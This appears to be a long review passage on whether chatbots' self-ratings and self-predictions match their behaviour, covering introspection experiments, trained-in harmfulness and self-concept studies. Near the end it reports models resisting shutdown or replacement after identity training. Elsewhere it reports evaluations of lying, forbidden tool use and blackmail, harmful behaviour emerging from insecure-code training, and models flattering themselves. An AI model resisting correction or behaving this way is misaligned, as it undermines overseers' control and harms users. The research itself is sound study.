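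People's ratings were noisy, so even a perfect self-description could have reached a correlation of only about 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. This noise can't explain why guardedness showed no positive link, because people rated that trait most reliably.

Self-ratings predicted behaviour best for verbosity, at about 71% of its ceiling. Verbosity may be easier to describe because it is visible and carries little moral weight, but guardedness is also visible and was predicted less well. Self-rated verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a reply (r = 0.12), so it may track unrequested extras more than length. With only 25 models, the 95% confidence interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so even this exception is uncertain.

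The study answers the objection about human traits but leaves other objections to questionnaires open. Some of the 300 items described a situation and offered four possible responses instead of a scale of agreement. When both kinds of item covered the same habit, the models' rankings on one kind were unrelated to their rankings on the other. Models may therefore answer agreement scales in a way that is specific to surveys. If so, a different kind of question might predict their behaviour better. The 20 requests were also a narrow sample of what chatbots do.

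### Why an AI judge's agreement counts for less

Contreras found that models' self-rated responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings, but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. Using only AI judges would have made the self-ratings look predictive.

Suppose that self-reports, judges and people all pick up a single quality, responsiveness, with strengths a, b and c between 0 and 1. The three correlations would then be

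r(self, judges) = ab, r(judges, people) = bc, r(self, people) = ac

Multiplying the first two gives ab²c, which can't be larger than ac because b² is at most 1. So the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. It was only 0.18, which suggests that self-reports and AI judges share something that people's ratings lack. But with only 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance.

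One possible explanation for the agreement between self-descriptions and judges' ratings is that chatbots share an idea of what a good assistant is like. The judges are also post-trained chatbots, and may recognise the style that other chatbots have learned to claim for themselves. Reply length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't account for the agreement, so the usual corrections for a judge's bias towards long answers wouldn't remove it.

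This matters for the encouraging result from Vaugrante and colleagues, who also used an AI judge to measure harmfulness. Dangerous advice is probably easier to recognise than responsiveness, and their models differed far more from each other than ordinary chatbots do. Human ratings of the same replies would still make the result more convincing. In the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the judge only had to identify which of two actions a reply recommended, so shared taste could influence its judgements much less.

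### Narrow intentions and earlier answers

Broad traits don't predict particular actions well in people either, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20. People's stated intentions for a specific situation predict their actions much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore compared Big Five questions with questions about specific intentions, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" for a card game. They tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task as *The Personality Illusion*.

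When models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, their specific answers correlated with their behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. No Big Five trait correlated above 0.07 on those tasks. Including the test of implicit bias lowers the average for specific answers to 0.25, because the correlation on that test was negative. Models that expressed a stronger intention to sort words without bias sorted them in a more stereotyped way. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this from research on people.

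They then put the questions and the task in separate conversations:

| Behaviour | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to the user | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

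The last column shows whether a model behaved similarly with and without the questions in its context. Its behaviour differed for sycophancy, which suggests that the earlier answer caused the match between self-description and behaviour.

A model's earlier answer can make its behaviour match its self-description even if it has no settled tendency. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it would be a good plan to play a card game cautiously, and it agrees. When the game starts, the model is continuing a text in which the assistant has just committed to caution, so cautious play becomes more likely. In another run, the researcher asks about bold play, and the model agrees again and plays boldly. Across many runs, stated intention and behaviour are then correlated, although the questions produced both.

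The same could happen to someone who asks a chatbot how compassionate it is, gets a 9, and then describes a bad day in the same chat. If the reply is kind, that may be partly because of the 9. Describing the bad day in a new conversation, with any memory feature off, is a fairer test.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations, at about 0.65 each. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but did not produce a clearly positive correlation in any of the other nine.

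The strongest evidence that a model's self-description can reflect something lasting comes from honesty about confidence. Kocielnik and colleagues treat this result as provisional because, given how they varied the honesty questions, they could not run one of their checks.

### Preferences that predict advice

The strongest positive results concern preferences, such as which of two causes a model favours. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to compare 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time. They separately asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers were almost identical, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. Models also refused more often to give donation advice about recipients they ranked low.

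Preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One tended the other way, and two showed no clear link. On longer tasks that used tools, the researchers found no effect, though they tried only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it.

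The near-perfect match for advice is less surprising given that "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions, which a model can answer from the same learned associations. Slama and colleagues also told the models that the decision was subjective, which may have led them to use their own preferences. The result still shows that a stated preference can carry over into a fresh conversation that doesn't include the earlier answer.

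Consistent choices don't guarantee that a model's preferences will affect the rest of its behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings built from some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with 94% accuracy, but the title reports a gap between those preferences and behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test by making twenty models carry out the tasks they choose, because a model gives up nothing by stating a preference that has no consequences.

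How well a model's stated values predict its choices also depends on the answers it is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set those values against each other. When the models had to pick a side every time, the match between stated values and choices varied widely. When they could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the questions about values, but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the match improved, rising from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.

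The improvement came from leaving out the neutral answers. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and a model forced to choose in every pair has to pick a value even when it has no preference. If it can decline, the ranking uses only the pairs where it has a clear preference, and those preferences are more likely to show up in its choices. The higher figure therefore applies only to those preferences.

When neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. These models avoided choosing so often that too few decisions remained to produce a reliable ranking. The low correlation is therefore only weak evidence that stated values and conduct conflict, but it shows that much of the apparent match depends on forcing a choice.

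Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match its ranking less closely, including for every Claude model. So showing a model its earlier statement doesn't always make it act more consistently with that statement, and a list of 16 abstract values may give less guidance than a plan for one card game.

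### Where a one-word trait score falls

A model's self-description is more likely to predict its behaviour when the question names a particular action in a particular setting, and when the behaviour is closely related to the answer. For example, a stated preference between donations is closely related to advice about donations. Prediction is also more likely to succeed if the behaviour stays the same regardless of what came earlier in the conversation, and if the model can decline to answer when it has no clear tendency. Behaviour can also match a self-description more closely because the model gave that description earlier in the same conversation, but this doesn't help predict its behaviour in the next one.

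The question "How compassionate are you, from 0 to 10?" has almost none of these advantages. It names no action or setting, covers everything from tone of voice to sacrifice, and requires a number even if the model has no settled tendency. The closest evidence is therefore the near-zero results for Big Five traits and the average of 0.09 for Contreras's questionnaire. Those questionnaires averaged many answers per trait, so a single score would probably predict behaviour no better. A single score for intelligence is just as broad, although it could be more accurate because a model may have had access to its own test results.

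None of these studies tested whether a bare trait score predicts behaviour, and a large enough difference between models might still show up in their scores. The models that were deliberately made worse did correctly rate themselves as worse. But a compassion score of 8 rather than 7 is little reason to choose one ordinary chatbot over another.

A narrower question is more likely to get an answer that predicts behaviour, such as "If I tell you I've decided to stop taking my medication, will you question the decision or support it?" The user can then mention the decision in several new conversations, without asking for a prediction, and count how many replies question it and how many support it. A correct prediction is useful, but it wouldn't yet show that the model knows anything about itself, because most people could have guessed the same about any well-known chatbot.

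## Whether a model knows anything particular about itself

A model that correctly predicts its own behaviour may know something about itself in particular, or it may only know what models are generally like. To tell which, researchers have to compare the model's description of itself with what someone else could have said about it.

### What an outsider could have said

The argument that a model has privileged access, meaning self-knowledge that an outsider lacks, needs two premises. The model must describe itself correctly, and an outsider with the same information must not be able to describe it as well. If both are true, the model must have drawn on something only it has, such as its own internal activity. An accurate self-description satisfies only the first premise.

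Suppose there are 100 chatbots and 95 of them are polite. If all 100 call themselves polite, 95 are right. But someone who has never used them and assumes that all chatbots are polite is also right about 95. Only the five rude chatbots can provide evidence of self-knowledge. If they call themselves rude while the others call themselves polite, all 100 answers are right, five more than the outsider got.

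Even those five answers might not be enough. If a company trained the rude chatbots on insulting replies, anyone who had read those replies could have predicted the result. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) therefore give the outsider more information. By their definition, a model knows a fact about itself through introspection only if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. For example, a model may be right that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers, but if its training included many corrections of its multiplication, another model could have reached the same conclusion from them.

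### Predicting a one-word reply

Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict small details of their own behavior. They showed a model a prompt, such as an unfinished list of animals, and asked for one property of the reply it would give, such as the second letter. Then they gave it the same prompt in a separate session and compared its actual reply with the prediction. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning, so it couldn't write the reply first and then find the letter in it.

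Without special training, models predicted their own replies about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, which was more capable overall, predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own replies correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. General ability can't explain both gaps. With more training, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's 48.5%.

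In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, even though the researchers hadn't retrained those predictions.

The researchers suggest that a model predicts a property of its own reply by self-simulation, which means it works out internally what it would reply and then picks out the property. Another model can't run the same computation, so this would count as privileged access. Self-simulation would also explain why the models couldn't predict properties of longer replies, such as the tone of a film review or the name of a story's main character. Perhaps a model can work out one word internally but not several hundred.

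Llama also had no advantage in predicting the behaviour that most resembles a trait, which was whether it would change its answer after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

These are old models, but the contrast matters for self-ratings. A model can't work out its compassion score by simulating one short reply, because the score isn't a property of any single reply.

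### Noticing a planted thought

Researchers can change a model's internal state and see whether it notices, instead of asking about its behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded a Claude model's internal activity on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activity on an ordinary prompt. Adding the difference to the model's activity introduces the idea of capitals, or of shouting, without changing the text it reads. Lindsey then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

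At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. An outsider who saw only the prompt could not have done this, because the prompt was the same with or without an injection.

Later experiments suggest that models detect less than this implies. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3 235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on where in the network they planted the concept, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". At one setting where detection worked well, it also answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts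 more often.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The models may detect that something is unusual without recognising what it is or where it came from. Macar, Yang and colleagues find in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection is strongest when a model answers as a post-trained assistant, so this ability may also depend on post-training.

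*Introspection Adapters* (2026) treats reporting a momentary state, such as a planted thought, as a different ability from reporting a lasting tendency, such as compassion. A model that can do one can't necessarily do the other.

A model's numerical rating of itself can have an internal cause without being specific to the trait or to the model. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's internal activity towards one end of a mood, its mood rating moved in the expected direction by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 9. But the rating was tied most closely to the mood it was supposed to describe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and mood. The ratings also changed little when the question was about how the user seemed instead of how the model felt.

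### Models trained to misbehave

Experiments that train a model into a new habit and then ask it about that habit come closer to testing whether models know their own traits. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models could then state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025). The training had not taught the models to describe themselves.

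*Introspection Adapters* calls this untrained ability unreliable. It may also require no self-examination. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small addition to a model's weights is enough to produce the ability, and that adding a single direction to the model's internal activity reproduces the trained behaviour. One small change could therefore alter both how a model behaves and how it describes itself, without the description being based on the behaviour.

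Vaugrante and colleagues applied the idea to harmfulness. Of these studies, theirs is the closest to what people ask chatbots, because one of its four question formats was a rating from 0 to 10. Besides the models trained on wrong trivia answers, they trained a second set on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions, then retrained it on secure ones. On a scale where 1 is fully malign, the average self-rating across both sets and all six pairs of traits rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19 after the correction.

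The overall averages hide large differences between models. The next table covers only the scale from harmless to harmful. Before any training, the three GPT-4.1 models rated themselves between 0.00 and 0.06, and their measured harmfulness was 0.07 or 0.08.

| Model and training | Self-rating after harmful training | Measured harm | Self-rating after correction | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
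| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Self-ratings and measured harm don't share a unit. Measured harm comes from the worst of ten replies to each provocative prompt, so the near-match between 0.59 and 0.60 for the mini trivia model doesn't mean that its self-rating was exactly right. Comparing directions of change and rankings is fairer. Both measures rose in all six models after the harmful training. The correction didn't reduce the nano code model's harmfulness, and its self-rating didn't fall either.

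The self-ratings were less informative after the correction. The rank correlation between self-rating and measured harm is about 0.41 for the six corrected models, calculated from the published averages, compared with 0.79 for all 15 versions. Six models are too few for a precise figure, but much of the correlation across all 15 seems to come from the large differences between original, spoiled and corrected models.

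The strongest point for self-knowledge is that the trivia questions had nothing to do with violence or prejudice. Someone who saw only the 800 wrong answers would probably predict a model that is bad at trivia, not one that gives dangerous advice and calls itself harmful. Song and colleagues offer another explanation for results of this kind, which is that the text a model first learned from may already link bad code with people who describe their code as dangerous, so training on one could bring out the other. Wrong answers and malicious speakers might be linked in the same way.

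The corrected trivia models fit that explanation quite well. Someone who knew only that a model had just learned 800 correct answers might guess that it was now harmless. The mini and nano models' self-ratings moved most of the way towards harmless, but their replies remained quite harmful.

### Replies without a number

Leaving out replies without a number, as Vaugrante and colleagues did, could distort the comparison if training also changes how often a model gives one. Suppose that, out of 500 replies, the original model answers 0 in 100 and says in the other 400 that it has no rating. After harmful training, it gives a number every time, with an average of 6. If the refusals don't count, the average rises from 0 to 6. If each refusal counts as a neutral 5, the original average is

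(100 × 0 + 400 × 5) / 500 = 4

and the rise is only 2 points. Neither method is clearly right, because a refusal isn't a 5, but leaving it out treats a model that usually declines to answer as if it were sure it was harmless. The number of refusals should therefore appear beside the average.

The exclusions are unlikely to explain the study's main result, because the trivia models rated themselves highest when choosing between two words, and in that test the researchers kept unclear answers and scored them 0.5.

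The study also never asked the spoiled models how harmful AI systems are in general. If the training made them describe every AI as harmful, they would have rated themselves as more harmful even without knowing anything particular about themselves.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Song and colleagues objected to the comparison Binder and colleagues used. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because of those differences rather than because Llama has special knowledge of itself. A better outsider would be a model almost identical to the one it predicts.

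They tested this with grammar, where a model's actual preference is easy to measure. Take the invented pair "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model assigns each sentence a probability, and its direct preference is

Δ(direct) = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model has privileged access to itself, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's. The study's 21 open models included some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

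The near-twins' probabilities fitted a model's answers about as well as its own did. Even within one model, stated and direct preferences never correlated above 0.25 across the 294 sentence pairs analysed. The researchers also found no sign of privileged access when the models chose the next word in a text, including texts made of random words. The models answered the grammar questions well above chance, so they had understood the task, but they seem to have answered from a general knowledge of grammar rather than from their own probabilities.

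Grammar is very different from compassion, and Song and colleagues note that larger, closed models might do better. Still, the experiment has an advantage over studies of traits because it compares a model's statements with something the researchers could measure exactly.

Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier experiment that seemed to require privileged access. The models in that experiment had learned to predict labels calculated from their own internal activity, but a simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted the labels at least as well. When the researchers rearranged the labels so that they could no longer be predicted from the words, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the most common label.

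### The same question about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this kind of comparison for behaviour that users and developers care about. They used nine evaluations:

- bias between demographic groups in decisions such as loans
- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
- accuracy on exam questions
- choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points
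- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer
- passing that customer to a human
- lying under pressure
- harmful acts such as blackmail when the model's goals are under threat

Six of the twelve entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were three larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each entered once with reasoning and once without.

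For each evaluation, the researchers measured how often a model behaved a certain way under different conditions. In the second test, for example, the conditions were school and university subjects, and a model might give in often on law but rarely on chemistry. The model then predicted its own rates. The main score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, so a model that predicted 0% every time scored zero. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% every time when asked how often it would give in.

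The researchers varied how much the model knew and whom the question was about. A generic-agent question asks about capable AI agents in general instead of about the model itself. The average correlations were as follows:

| Information | Model about itself | Same model about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves | Outside model given the same record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | – |
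| Model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | – |

A model given only a description could barely predict its own behaviour. Showing it the exact questions helped, but it did no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general (difference −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.03). An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, given a model's past record, predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself could.

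The 0.35 for other models is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison uses each model's answers separately. These correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the answers contained much self-knowledge, the gap should have been far larger than 0.02.

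Models clearly made more favorable predictions when asked about themselves. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.19), for example 25% instead of 40%. The difference was 0.09 when models saw the exact questions. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons, but it matches the flattering tendency in questionnaire scores.

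The larger models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models' (difference 0.02, interval −0.12 to 0.17), though the interval is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

### How much there was to know

A low correlation can mean that a model doesn't know its own behaviour, or that the measurements are too noisy to show what it knows. Suppose a model really gives in to users on 30% of chemistry questions and 40% of law questions. With 20 questions on each subject, the measured rates will come out in the wrong order about a fifth of the time, and even a perfect prediction would then look partly wrong.

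Blandfort and Pawar calculated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that could be expected from a perfect predictor. It equals the square root of the measured rates' reliability. When the models could see the exact questions, their self-predictions typically reached 27% of this ceiling. Noise can't explain most of that shortfall. They excluded combinations of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5, and those where the behaviour never varied, for example because the model never resorted to blackmail or similar acts.

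A perfect measurement would still reveal no self-knowledge if all models behaved alike. To estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own, the researchers compared its rates with the average rates of the other models:

model-specific share = 1 − (r(pool) / c)²

where r(pool) is the correlation between the two. On exam questions it averaged 0.83. Assuming a ceiling of 0.85, the share is 1 − (0.83 / 0.85)², or about 0.05, and the published estimate is about 0.04. Models largely find the same subjects hard. A model that knows which subjects are hard for AI in general therefore knows nearly everything there is to predict, and the lack of a self-advantage on this test means very little.

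The correlation measures whether a model knows which subjects it is stronger and weaker in, not whether it knows its overall level. These results therefore don't show whether a self-rating of 8 for intelligence is too high, or whether a model knows that it is more capable than its rivals.

The null result is stronger evidence where models differ more. On the bias evaluation, which had 33 test conditions and a large model-specific share, the correlation was 0.26 for both the question about the model itself and the generic-agent question. The model-specific share was highest on the airline tests, at up to about 0.97. On those tests, correlations were higher when models were asked about themselves (0.11 for breaking rules and 0.22 for passing the customer on) than about AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). This difference is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the correlations were about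 as high using other models' answers about themselves (0.24 and 0.21). The airline correlations also rest on only seven conditions per model, and the models saw just the beginning of a long exchange.

After allowing for what the models had in common, self-predictions based on the exact questions still added a little information (partial correlation 0.12, interval 0.05 to 0.20). Some of this could be self-knowledge, but it could also come from details in the questions that the other models' average behaviour didn't reflect.

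Other recent studies disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict their own and each other's behaviour, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model explaining its own behaviour. But *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies (how they choose their outputs), although performance didn't carry over easily between models or tasks. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate answers alone often can't settle the question, and that researchers need to trace how a model produces its report.

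### A large change and a usual rate

The spoiled models' self-ratings moved with their behaviour, while ordinary models could hardly predict their own. Both results can be true, partly because the spoiled models had changed so much. Suppose a self-rating from 0 to 1 has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. If one version of a model is 0.6 more harmful than another, their self-ratings will come out in the right order more than 99% of the time. If two ordinary chatbots differ by only 0.05, their self-ratings will be in the right order about 59% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. (The figures are invented, and they assume that the errors follow a bell curve.)

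The questions in the two studies also differed. Vaugrante and colleagues asked whether a model was harmful overall, while Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations it would misbehave more often. A model might be able to answer the first question but not the second, just as a person can know that they have become more irritable since they stopped sleeping well without knowing whether they snap at colleagues more on Mondays or on Fridays.

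Blandfort and Pawar suggest why the second kind of question is so hard for a language model. A model computes its reply when it reads a single prompt, so training can teach it to report a property of that reply. This fits Binder and colleagues' success with second letters. But a model never computes its rate across hundreds of situations in one step, because that rate is only a summary of how it would respond to each of them. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records. The training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

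A compassion score is more like a rate across situations than a property of one reply. But it is also an overall level, like the harmfulness that the spoiled models reported, and the correlations in *Strangers to Themselves* don't test levels. A very large change in a model's compassion might therefore show up in its score. To find out whether the change was specific to the model, a researcher should also ask it to rate AI agents in general and check that only its self-rating changed.

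### When the description comes first

A language model's description of itself can come before its behaviour and change it. People usually assume that an accurate self-description follows from behaviour, as when a kind person notices that they are kind and says so.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained versions of five open models to give different answers about what "I" refers to. The answers were the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the running process, the whole model family, the model's goal and its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues, after removing anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement, so the dialogues described what the model was but not what it should want.

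The models then faced written scenarios in which a maintainer proposed to end one of these things. Each version rejected the proposal that threatened its own "self" more often than the original model did:

| What the model learned that it was | Increase in rejections, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its weights | 45 |
| The running process | 52 |
| The model family | 27 |
| Its goal | 8 |
| Its preferences | 24 |

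In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models were less likely to reject changes to the other four things, so they hadn't simply become more resistant to change. Their answers also fit the description they had learned. Models that identified with their weights approved a shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over the work, and 18% of the time if an unrelated model would. The original models approved it 47% and 58% of the time, respectively.

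The experiment tested identity rather than traits, and the models chose between written options instead of acting. Training a model on sentences such as "I am patient with people in distress" might have a weaker effect, or none. But the result makes it harder to interpret a match between self-rated compassion and compassionate conduct. If a developer trains a chatbot to describe itself as compassionate, and this makes its replies kinder, its score will be accurate even though the chatbot never observed its own behaviour. This effect would last across conversations, unlike that of an earlier answer in the same chat, so the score could help users predict how the chatbot will treat them. It still wouldn't be evidence of privileged access, because anyone who had read the training sentences could make the same prediction.
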